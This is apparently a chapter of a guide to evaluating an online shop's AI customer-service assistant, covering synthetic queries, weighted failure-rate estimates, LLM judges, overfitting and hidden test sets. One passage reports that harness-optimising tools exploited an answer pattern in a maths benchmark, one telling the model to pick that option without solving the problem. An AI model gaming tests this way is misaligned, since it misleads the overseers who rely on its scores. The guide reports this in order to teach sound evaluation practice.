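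In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) checked whether a public test of search engines favoured certain systems. Almost all types of system scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and systems built on GPT models did particularly well when GPT-4 had written the queries or judged the results. The systems' rankings changed less than their scores. The test had only 31 synthetic queries, 18 of them from GPT-4, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, if the shop's assistant runs on one company's model, it would be wise to have another company's model write the test questions.

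### Where the difference comes from

Several causes are at work, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Questions generated from documents cover only what the documents contain. Each page gets a few questions, whether or not anyone needs the information on it. If the shop generated questions from 40 pages of its website, the cookie policy would get as many as the refund policy, and "wheres my parcel" would never appear, because no page has the answer.

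Generated questions can also draw on knowledge of the answer. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 short descriptions of people who need information. In one, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person who had read only the description might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which contains terms the friend would probably learn from the search results.

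The researchers collected 77,004 queries from eight models and looked for terms that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from both the description and the queries people had written. They found such terms in 97 of the 100 topics. When the models saw only the description, a third of their queries contained at least one such term, so a model can leak these terms from what it learned in training, without seeing the documents. Instructing the models to avoid such terms reduced the share to about a fifth.

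The automatic count includes false alarms. Human reviewers thought an ordinary person would have had to look up 45.5% of the terms they checked, or 68.2% counting terms that somebody might know from personal experience. Deleting the leaked terms worsened search results more than deleting the same number of other words, so leaked terms make some test questions too easy. But their frequency explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores, which means most of the difference between generated and human queries has other causes.

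Ma and colleagues almost eliminated the leak for 99 topics by generating hundreds of queries per topic and selecting those without suspicious terms. But their filter identifies leaked terms partly by their absence from human queries, and the researchers had about 100 of those per topic. A team without real queries can't copy this. Asking a model to do the filtering instead is risky, because six models classed as common knowledge between 16% and 32% of the terms that people would have had to look up.

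Fluent style is a more obvious cause. In the Danish study, 97.5% of the conversational versions were well-formed sentences, compared with 21% of the real queries. Style is also the easiest difference to change, but the keyword versions show that changing it can achieve little.

Language models also favour typical outputs, so their queries vary too little. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating searches for Airbnb, the holiday rental site. One established method, which works from the text of a listing, produced queries of three to eight words 98.9% of the time. Its average of six words wasn't far from the real average of 4.4, but it produced no queries of one or two words, which made up 35% of real searches.

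Another cause is that people leave out context. A customer writing with an order, a courier's text message or a half-finished return form in front of them omits whatever seems obvious. A student, who knows their own course and year, might just ask "Timetable?" A generator that has only the timetable page has no personal context to omit, so it usually writes a question that a stranger could understand.

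Finally, generated inputs lose some of the behavior that comes from having a real need. A customer whose refund is late may write three times, get angry or refuse the first explanation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this is lost when a language model plays the customer. The study used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. For these tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played customers, all with the same agent.

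The simulated customers were more cooperative and less varied than the people. They tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer. The people in the study were paid to act out a task and had no money at stake, so simulated customers could differ more from real ones.

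The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), one agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two Claude models simulated the user. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with participants in the United States by about 15 points on average. A shop that tested its assistant on simulated customers and then switched to a newer model for the simulation could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in the assistant.

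### Better personas, real examples and matched distributions

Defenders of synthetic inputs can reply that these studies used crude generators. One suggestion is to give the model a more detailed persona, such as a retired teacher who rarely shops online. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models by having them answer as people defined by age, education, politics and similar facts, using two large surveys that real people had answered.

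The models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Larger models were no better in this respect. The overall spread of answers was much closer to reality, especially when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice.

The study concerns survey opinions, so its result may not apply to questions for an assistant, and Chen and colleagues don't rule out that richer personas would work better. But the result is a reason for caution, because a shop that asks for messages from elderly customers may get a set in which nearly every customer is confused by the website. In the DataMorgana experiment, too, varying the type of user increased the variety of questions much less than varying the phrasing did.

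Another suggestion is *seeding*, which means giving the generator real messages to imitate. Before Airbnb had any real searches in ordinary language, it described trips to people, asked what they would type to find a place, and kept about 500 answers. Wei and colleagues gave a model one of these answers to imitate, along with two listings from a past search, and asked for a query that fitted the first listing better than the second. After the launch, they tried the same method with real searches as the examples.

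| Source of the queries | One or two words | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Real searches | 34.9% | 4.4 words |
| Survey answers | 15.6% | 7.2 words |
| Generated from survey answers | 3.9% | 6.2 words |
| Generated from real searches | 8.1% | 5.5 words |
| Generated from listing text alone | 0% | 6.0 words |

Seeding helped a lot compared with using the listing text alone, and the seeded queries mentioned features such as location and amenities in roughly the right proportions. But even with real searches to imitate, the model produced very short queries less than a quarter as often as people did. On the researchers' measure of difference in length, where 0 means identical, the queries generated from real searches scored 0.75. The raw survey answers scored 0.15, closer to real searches than anything the model generated. The task may partly explain the shortage of short queries, since a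 query needs some detail to distinguish two listings.

The Danish generator's prompt also included queries from the production logs as a guide to style, but its raw output still averaged 21.5 words.

A third option is to generate a large pool and select from it until the set matches real traffic. The shop could keep the proportions of topics, lengths and languages the same as in last month's conversations. This corrects only the properties the team measures. The Danish keyword versions nearly matched the real queries in average length but still led to the wrong advice. Selection also can't add what the pool lacks. If every generated question comes from a page that answers it, the selected set will have no questions like the half of the students' questions that no page answered.

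Matching generated inputs to real traffic requires a sample of that traffic, and a team that has one can often use the real messages instead. Matching makes more sense when privacy rules allow the team to count topics and lengths but not to store the text, or when the team has 50 real messages and needs 1,000.

All three methods rearrange information that the team already has, so none can reveal that customers have started asking about something new. If a courier goes on strike, hundreds of people may ask the shop whether they can collect their parcels themselves. A generator that works from last month's messages and the current policy pages is unlikely to write that question, however good its personas are. It also can't predict how many people will ask or whether they'll accept the answer.

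### Where synthetic inputs remain useful

Kucia and Gawlik don't recommend giving up generated questions. Their generated questions covered 165 pages and the students' questions covered 53, so the generated set could reveal a page that the search never finds, even if nobody in the survey asked about it. A shop's assistant, for example, has to be able to find the page about a safety recall, even though few customers will ever ask about it.

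Synthetic inputs are also valid when the test doesn't depend on how often people ask something. The assistant must never reveal another customer's address, however unusual the request, so an unrealistic attempt to extract one is still a fair test. A refund request on day 15 is also a fair test, because the refund rule determines the right answer. A single failure in either case is enough to show that the assistant can break the rule.

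Generated questions can also help with early choices if the options differ a lot. If a new search setting finds the right page for 40% of generated questions and the old one finds it for 85%, the shop can probably reject the new one without waiting for customers. If the figures are 85% and 90%, it should repeat the comparison on real messages before adopting the slower option.

After launch, developers can shift to generating the requests that are too rare in real traffic. Airbnb plans to train its search models on ten synthetic examples for each real one at first, then lower the ratio as searches accumulate and focus the synthetic examples on unusual requests.

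Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 questions from future users before launch, which takes no formal labelling. The Airbnb figures support this, since the survey answers were closer to real searches than the generated queries were. For its loyalty points feature, the shop could describe a situation to some existing customers, such as points missing after a return, and ask what they would type. Their answers will probably be longer and tidier than the messages customers send once the feature is live.

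## What a score means when the set keeps changing

By now the shop's team has chosen most of its cases because they were likely to be hard. The assistant's pass rate therefore doesn't measure the share of customers it serves well, and the rate changes whenever somebody adds a case. The scores are still useful, but only for some comparisons.

### Estimating the failure rate from a sample full of failures

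Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of one month's traces. She draws 100 at random from the 220 conversations that led to complaints and finds 45 failures. She draws the other 200 at random from the remaining 49,780 conversations and finds 8. That makes 53 failures in 300 traces, or 17.7%, although the assistant fails in about 4% of all conversations.

The raw figure is too high because complaints make up a third of the sample and only 0.44% of the traffic. The remedy is to calculate the failure rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of traffic:

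estimate = Σ *W* × *p*

Here *W* is a group's share of traffic and *p* is the failure rate among the traces read from it. For the shop, this gives

0.0044 × 45% + 0.9956 × 4% = 4.2%

In effect, each complaint in the sample stands for 2.2 conversations and each of the other traces stands for 249.

The standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically lies from the true rate, is

√(Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

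where *n* is the number of traces read from the group. It comes to 1.4 percentage points. Because the estimate depends so heavily on eight failures, the team should use a method suited to small counts, which gives a 95% range of about 2% to 8%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 ordinary traces. If the reviewer wanted only to measure the failure rate, the best split of 300 traces under Jerzy Neyman's 1934 formula would be about 3 complaints and 297 ordinary traces. But she found 45 failures to turn into cases in the 100 complaints, and would have found only about four in 100 random traces.

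### Unequal chances of selection

The same method works when every trace has its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views goes to posts that break a policy. Every day the system draws a sample that favors popular posts and those with high risk scores, then divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate usually becomes less precise but not biased. The estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is more evidence that complaints are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong.

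Very unequal chances make an estimate fragile. If the shop gave a trace a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection and it turned out to be a failure, it would stand for 5,000 conversations, a tenth of the month's traffic. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the Hájek estimator to reduce this instability. It divides by the sum of the sample's own weights. Pinterest's dashboards also show an *effective sample size*:

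(Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*²

where *a* is the weight of each item. With the weights of 2.2 and 249, the reviewer's 300 traces are worth about 202 equally weighted ones.

Weighting can't correct for failures that had no chance of selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on inputs likely to fail, but its estimate requires every failure to have some chance of selection. It also mixes in some ordinary inputs to keep the weights from growing too large. A team that reads only complaints, long conversations and flagged traces can't calculate its overall failure rate by weighting them.

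A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem either. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which people had rated every reply from 1 to 100. They sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of the others, then averaged the ratings as if the sample were random. The bias stayed about the same as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

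### Adding an LLM judge's verdicts

The shop's judge can grade all 50,000 conversations, but it flags 4,000 of them, or 8%, twice the true failure rate. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, in which *r* is the share of failures the judge catches (80% at the shop) and *f* is the share of good conversations it wrongly flags (5%):

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%

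The result depends heavily on *f*. If the judge flagged 6% of good conversations, the same 8% would imply a true rate of 2.7%. For very rare failures, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Dobi and colleagues measure their judge's errors on items drawn by the same random method as the main sample, because a hand-picked validation set can give the wrong error rates.

Kawano and colleagues discuss another way to combine a random sample with a judge, called *prediction-powered inference*. The version with an adjustable weight is

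estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose the reviewer reads 200 random traces and fails 4% of them, while the judge flags 10% of the same traces but only 8% of all traffic. The sample probably contains slightly too many difficult conversations, so the formula lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight λ.

With a judge this inaccurate, a λ of 1 would raise the standard error from 1.4 to 1.6 points. The best value, about 0.39, would lower it to 1.2 points and give an estimate of 3.2%. In one of the benchmark tests by Kawano and colleagues, which used another model's results as predictions, full correction also raised the typical error, from 8.2 points with no correction to 10.6, while a tuned λ lowered it to 8.0. They warn that the method can't repair a biased sample. In their collection of rated replies, people rated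 the replies they chose about 28 points higher than the others, but the judge scored them only about 5 points higher.

### Comparing scores from two versions of the set

Suppose the old assistant passed 90 of the shop's 100 cases in March. In April the team adds 50 difficult cases and releases a new assistant, which passes 122 of the 150. The reported score falls from 90% to 81%, and a manager asks what went wrong.

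Running both assistants on both versions of the set gives the answer:

| | Original 100 cases | Added 50 cases | All 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 90 (90%) | 10 (20%) | 100 (67%) |
| New assistant | 92 (92%) | 30 (60%) | 122 (81%) |

The new assistant is better on both parts, but the reported score fell because the new cases are harder. Comparing the two assistants within one column shows the gain from the new one, which is 2 points on the original set and about 15 on the enlarged set. Both figures are correct. They differ because the enlarged set has more of the cases where the new assistant improved.

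To make this comparison later, the team needs to save each version of the set with the prompt, model and grader used on it. If the judge's instructions changed in April, the team should grade both assistants' replies with the new instructions. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the team can compare the assistants only on the original 100 cases and should start a new line on the chart for the 150. A continuous line from 90% to 81% will mislead anyone who doesn't know about the added cases.

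Separate scores for different tasks also help, because a combined score depends on how many cases of each task the set contains. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small open-weight models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the user prompt, one model's score for citing its sources correctly fell from 26 to 9 out of 30.

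Whichever version the team uses, it should compare the assistants case by case. The two-point gain on the original set could mean that the new assistant fixed five cases and broke three. If each change were a coin toss, at least five of the eight would be improvements 36% of the time, so the gain is weak evidence of progress. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that testing two models on the same cases can also be more precise than comparing two separate confidence intervals. Cases that both assistants pass add no noise to the difference between their scores.

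Some teams compare versions of an agent on production traffic instead of stored cases. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports on a monitoring product that does this. A random split gives both versions the same mix of requests, but real customers experience the failures, and the team still has to detect them.

### Failures that disappear without a repair

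Suppose a team captures 100 failures, each of which recurs in 30% of runs. About 70 of the cases would pass on a rerun even if the assistant hadn't changed. So if 70 pass after the team changes the prompt, it can't conclude that the change fixed 70% of the failures.

This is *regression to the mean*. The team chose the cases because the assistant had failed them, but some of those failures were bad luck, so some of the cases would pass on the next run even with the old prompt. By chance alone, the number of passes could easily be anywhere from 61 to 79, so even 75 passes would be weak evidence that the new prompt helped.

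In practice, some failures recur every time and others rarely do. If *p* is the chance that the assistant fails a particular conversation, the expected failure rate when the team reruns its captured failures is

Σ *p*² / Σ *p*

where the sums run over all conversations. Conversations with a high *p* count for more because they are more likely to end up in the collection. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's conversations always fail and 10,000 fail 10% of the time. Each group produces about 1,000 failures a month, which makes the usual 2,000. On a rerun, the failure rate would be (1,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.01) / 2,000 = 55%. The unchanged assistant would therefore appear to have fixed 45% of its failures.

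To measure improvement, the team should run the old assistant again alongside the new one, with the same number of runs for each. If the old one passes 70 of the 100 cases and the new one passes 85, the best estimate of the improvement is 15 cases. The original failures show only that each case can fail, so the team shouldn't use them as the "before" score.

The same effect can also make the assistant appear to get worse. If the team fills its regression set with 100 cases that the assistant passed once, and the assistant passes each of them 95% of the time, about five will fail on the next run even though nothing has broken. The team should rerun those five on both the old and new versions before looking for a cause.

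Choosing the best of several prompts creates the same illusion. If ten prompts each have an 80% chance of passing any given case, the highest score on a set of 50 cases will typically be about 88%. The winning prompt will probably score about 80% on new cases. Ties can also mislead. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by about 8 percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

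Topics that look unusually bad also tend to improve without a repair. Kawano and colleagues deal with this by *smoothing*, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards the average of the other groups:

smoothed rate = γ × group's rate + (1 − γ) × average rate, where γ = σ² / (σ² + *d*)

Here *d* is the square of the group's standard error and σ is how much the true rates typically differ between groups. Suppose 3 of 20 Polish traces fail, a rate of 15% with a standard error of 8 points. If the average rate is 4% and σ is 4 points, γ is 0.2 and the smoothed rate is about 6%.

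Smoothing can hide a real problem. If the assistant does fail 15% of Polish customers, the smoothed estimate of 6% is much too low. With 200 traces and the same 15% failure rate, the estimate would rise to about 12%, so for a group that matters, reading more traces is safer than relying on the formula. Smoothing alone also did little in one test on 34 kinds of benchmark task, reducing the typical error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. The error fell to 6.1 points when the researchers also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

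### Cases chosen because one system failed them

Rerunning the old assistant doesn't remove every bias. Suppose the shop has two equally good assistants, A and B. Each would fail 2,000 of the month's conversations, but only 800 of those would be the same for both. Assume that each assistant behaves the same way on every run. If A is in production and the team saves 100 of its failures, A will fail all 100 and B will fail about 40. B appears far better, although both would fail customers equally often.

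The same bias could explain some of the 40-point gain on the 50 cases added in April. If the team collected them from the old assistant's failures, almost any different assistant would do better on them. The improvement on those cases may still be real, but the set lacks cases that the old assistant got right and the new one would get wrong.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this bias in test sets built to be hard. They started with four public test sets and 18 language models. They used each model in turn as an *adversary*, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representation of the text. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

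The remaining questions were hard for every model. On one set, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking depended on which adversary had chosen the questions. Models never rose in the ranking on questions they had helped filter, and they usually dropped several places, apart from the weakest models, which had little room to fall. The scores were also so close together that a few questions could change the order, so some of the instability was probably noise.

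Human annotators also agreed least on the filtered questions. Some may have been hard, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. A shop that keeps every case its assistant fails will collect wrong labels in the same way, because a right answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in questions that people had written to defeat a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, for example, scored well below chance on the questions written to defeat it. They had too few such sets to draw firm conclusions, and all the models are old. But the bias comes from how the cases are chosen, so using a stronger model doesn't remove it.

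The researchers recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a set is. The shop can compare its assistants most fairly on random conversations that neither assistant helped to choose. If it needs more failures than a random sample provides, it can run both assistants on the same random requests and collect failures from each. The set would then contain the 3,200 conversations that at least one assistant fails. A and B would each fail 2,000 of them, so their scores would correctly be equal.

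### What happens when a team keeps using the same set

The evaluation cases also affect the assistant, because the team keeps prompt changes that raise its score on them. Eventually the prompt may work better on those cases than it does for customers, which is called *overfitting*.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing a holdout set can make its score misleading. In one experiment, they generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss, and held out half of them. A program then looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, but it could do no better than 50% on new data because the labels were random. The program had used the holdout to choose the attributes,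 so the final test was no longer independent.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, restricts what the developer learns. If the scores on the training data and the holdout are close, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer gets a score with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. But the holdout had 10,000 records and the threshold for agreement was 4 points. With 50 cases and a true pass rate of 80%, the score has a standard error of almost 6 points before any noise is added, so the method isn't practical for a small team.

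Collecting a new test set for every version is safe but expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of cases needed:

*T* × ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

where *T* is the number of versions, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For ten versions, an error of 5 points and a 5% risk, the shop would need about 12,000 cases. If it had chosen all ten versions before seeing any results, one set of about 1,200 would be enough. These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary development may need fewer cases.

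Later evidence from image recognition was reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which developers had used for years. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. The researchers found little or no overfitting from the repeated use. But those test sets had at least 10,000 images, and a team with 100 cases can't expect the same protection.

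Programs can also try changes faster than people. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's *harness* (its prompts, tools and surrounding code) to raise its score. In 21 of the 25 combinations they tested, the score rose by more than chance would explain. On average, they attributed at least 54% of the gain to overfitting and 14% to extra computation, such as asking the model several times and taking a vote. An AI agent identified the overfitting and a person checked its work, so the split depends partly on their judgement.

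This happened in one benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 questions used for development, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always right. Three tools each found the pattern and wrote it into the harness, one of them as an explicit instruction to pick that option without solving the problem.

The held-out questions didn't expose this trick because they had the same pattern. With one tool's harness, a small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the 71 without it. The shop's day-10 counterparts guard against a similar shortcut, in which the assistant refuses every refund.

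Ding and colleagues also tried keeping the harness that scored best on a separate validation set instead of the one that scored best during development. This improved the result on unseen test questions in 10 of 16 combinations and worsened it in 6. In 14 of the 16, the gain on the test questions was still smaller than the gain measured during development.

Other projects found less overfitting. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) compares how well different prompts agreed with one another on 150 clinical notes used to tune them and on 150 held-out notes, and reports only small differences. However, prompts can agree on a wrong answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), tuning an agent raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper treats the similar gains as good evidence of a general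 improvement, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which could easily be luck.

### Four sets for four questions

No single score can answer all the questions a team has, so the shop needs to divide its tests.

| Set | Question it answers | Where the cases come from | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | How often does the assistant fail customers? | New traces every month, each with an equal chance of selection | A failure rate with a range, such as 4% (2% to 8%) |
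| Regression set | Has an old failure returned? | Repaired failures and their counterparts | A pass rate near 100% |
| Capability set | Is the assistant getting better at what it finds hard? | Open failures, hard inputs and useful synthetic cases | A pass rate well below 100% |
| Hidden set | Do improvements carry over to cases that nobody used to make them? | Some of the new cases, set aside before anyone works on a repair | A gain similar to that on the capability set |

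Separating capability sets from regression sets also resolves an apparent conflict in the advice. According to hamel.dev, a team passing 100% of its tests probably isn't challenging its system, and a 70% pass rate may be more informative. That makes sense for a capability set, but on a regression set a 70% pass rate would mean that many old failures had returned.

The random sample is slow to show small improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 3%, the shop would have to read more than 5,000 traces before the change and as many after it. The regression and capability sets can give faster results on specific failures, but they can't show how many customers benefit.

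The hidden set works only if whoever is improving the system, whether a person or a model, can't see it. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a model that improves an agent's harness can read the results of individual development cases, but it gets only a total score for the validation cases. It can't access the test cases until it has submitted its final version. Access controls enforce these limits, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. Reports also need checking because they can reveal answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had to remove expected answers from the failure report that its coding agents received.

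When the shop divides its cases between the capability set and the hidden set, it should keep near-copies together. If a late request to return trainers is in the capability set and the same request about boots is in the hidden set, a narrow repair could pass both. Taking some hidden cases from later weeks makes the test stricter, because those requests didn't exist when the team wrote the repair.

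The size of the hidden set also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes hidden sets of only four to eight cases, where one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points, and skips the hidden set when there are fewer than 20 cases in total. Suppose the shop has 100 hidden cases, and its prompt changes raise the capability score from 40% to 70%. If the hidden score rises from 40% to 65%, most of the improvement carries over to new cases. If it rises only to 45%, the team has probably tuned the assistant to the cases it could see.

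An LLM judge needs its own hidden set, because a team can overfit the judge's prompt too. For each failure mode, hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples. The judge's prompt can include 10–20% of them, another 40–45% are for refining the prompt, and the remaining 40–45% are for one final test.

A hidden set loses its value once its results start to guide changes. If the shop rejects three versions because of their scores on the hidden set and releases the fourth, the fourth version's score is probably a little too high, because the shop used that set to choose it. The team can then move those cases into the visible sets and hold back new ones.

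## Correcting and retiring old cases

If the shop's team adds 50 cases a month to its original 50 and never removes any, it will have 650 after a year. Suppose it runs each case five times before every change to the assistant, each run takes 30 seconds, and 20 runs can happen at the same time. The wait for results then grows from about 6 minutes to about 80.

False alarms become more common as the evaluation set grows. If the assistant passes each regression case 99.5% of the time, it has a 78% chance of passing all the cases in a set of 50, but only an 8% chance in a set of 500. Many of the cases will also repeat one another, and some will have outdated answers. Those with outdated answers do the most harm, because the team may change a good assistant to make it pass them.

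### When the policy changes

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt to changing business rules. After each rule update, it recomputes the answer to every old support ticket and sorts the tickets by whether their rule changed, stayed the same or is new. Each rule's record lists the documents that state it, including outdated versions, and the actions it governs. If each of the shop's cases lists the rules it depends on, the team can find every case affected by a rule change with one search.

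Suppose the shop extends its refund window from 14 days to 21.

| Refund request | Decision before | Decision now | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Refund | Refund | Checks whether the pass rule mentions 14 days |
| Day 20 | Refuse | Refund | Reverses the pass rule |
| Day 22 | No case | Refuse | Writes a case close to the new limit |
| Day 45 | Refuse | Refuse | Changes "14 days" to "21 days" in the pass rule |

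The day-45 case is easy to overlook because the decision stays the same. The team also has to add the new policy page to the stored state of every refund case.

When developers change a case's stored answer, they should record whether the change corrected a mistake or followed a change of policy. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests for decisions under written rules, gives the example of an account suspected of abusing a referral scheme. "No violation" scored four points and "misleading ad copy" scored three. The original rule was to choose the highest score, which meant taking no action, but the stored answer was to close the account. A new rule that gave priority to closure would make the stored answer right. The audit classes such a rule change as a policy amendment instead of a corrected answer.

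The team should regrade old replies if the label was wrong all along, but keep the old scores if the policy changed, because an assistant that refused a refund on day 20 was right at the time.

### The study that named criteria drift

Reviewers' standards can change even under a fixed policy. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift after watching nine developers write tests with a tool called EvalGen. The tool uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria for a good output and write several checks for each, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

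All the participants had built systems on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write tests while thinking aloud. The system under test used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. Seven participants started from criteria and two started by grading outputs. One of the seven said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

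The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Five of them wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another saw that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be. Several went back to change earlier grades, but one participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades.

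Participants rated how well the finished checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Part of the problem was that people meant different things by the same criterion. For example, two participants got identical code that looked for the "#" character. It suited the one who would accept "Nike" without the symbol, but not the one who wanted nothing extracted from a hashtag.

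One short session with nine people can't show how much standards drift over months. Most of the participants were also new to the task, and the standards of someone who has applied the shop's refund policy for years may drift less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more assignments and then regrade the earlier ones.

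Some drift may just be a lowering of the standard. For example, a model can satisfy "most items are proper nouns" more easily than "all items are proper nouns". Before the shop relaxes a pass rule, someone should write down why customers would be content with the weaker one.

### Old labels and LLM judges

Suppose the shop's expert decides that when the assistant passes a customer to a human, it must say how long the wait will be. The team has 80 labelled replies for testing its judge, 40 good and 40 bad. Ten of the good ones don't mention the wait, so they are bad under the new standard, which leaves 30 good and 50 bad. A judge that matched every old label now catches only 40 of the 50 bad replies.

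If the team updates the judge's instructions but not the labels, a judge that applies the new standard perfectly will appear to raise ten false alarms on 40 replies labeled good, and the team might go back to the old judge. The examples in the judge's prompt also need new labels, or they will contradict the instructions. It's best to relabel only the replies that the new standard affects, hide the earlier verdicts from the reviewer, and keep the old labels with their dates.

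A judge can also change because its supplier updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a set of *anchors*, cases with fixed human labels that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. If its verdicts on the anchors shift, the judge has changed. If they hold steady while scores on new traffic fall, the cause is probably a change in the assistant or in what customers are asking. The anchors should test rules that rarely change, since changing a rule would require new labels and a new baseline.

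Frequently updating a judge's prompt does not guarantee accuracy. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of high and low scores partway through. In one set of runs, a judge whose scoring guide was rewritten at intervals had a typical error of 0.38 points before the change, less than half that of a judge with a fixed prompt. Just after the change, its error rose to 0.67, slightly worse than the fixed judge's. By the end it had fallen to 0.48, about a third lower than the fixed judge's.

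Rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors were high did at least as well as rewriting it on a fixed schedule in seven of eight comparisons. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the system an immediate human score for every reply, while the shop would have scores only for the few replies its reviewers grade. The human scoring standard also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test recovery from criteria drift.

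### Merging, moving and deleting

Suppose eight stored cases are late requests to return different shoes, and on every version of the assistant either all eight have passed or all eight have failed. The team can keep two and add the other six to the count of times the failure occurred. If all eight have always passed, their matching results are little evidence that they test the same thing, so a person has to check.

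Once the assistant reliably passes a capability case, the case can move to the regression set, which Anthropic calls "graduating". One pass isn't enough to show reliability, but 29 straight passes would make a failure rate of 10% or more unlikely. The team then needs a harder capability case to replace it. hamel.dev advises trying to make a test harder before retiring it.

The team can delete cases from the set if they cover features the shop no longer offers or if nobody can repair them. It should archive these cases with the reason for removal, in case the feature returns. Somebody also has to be responsible for maintaining the set. At Anthropic, it worked best for a dedicated team to own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the cases.

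### How often to review traces and run tests

Reviews of fresh traces show which cases are out of date. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between reviews. New systems need a full analysis every week until their failure patterns stabilize, while stable ones may need it only monthly. The team should also run a full analysis after an incident, a jump in complaints, or a major change to the prompt or model. These numbers are based on consulting experience rather than experiments.

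Reviewing 100 traces at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. Yan and colleagues add that the cases held back for testing should reflect recent traffic, including its typing errors. When a policy changes, developers should correct or retire the affected cases without waiting for the next review.

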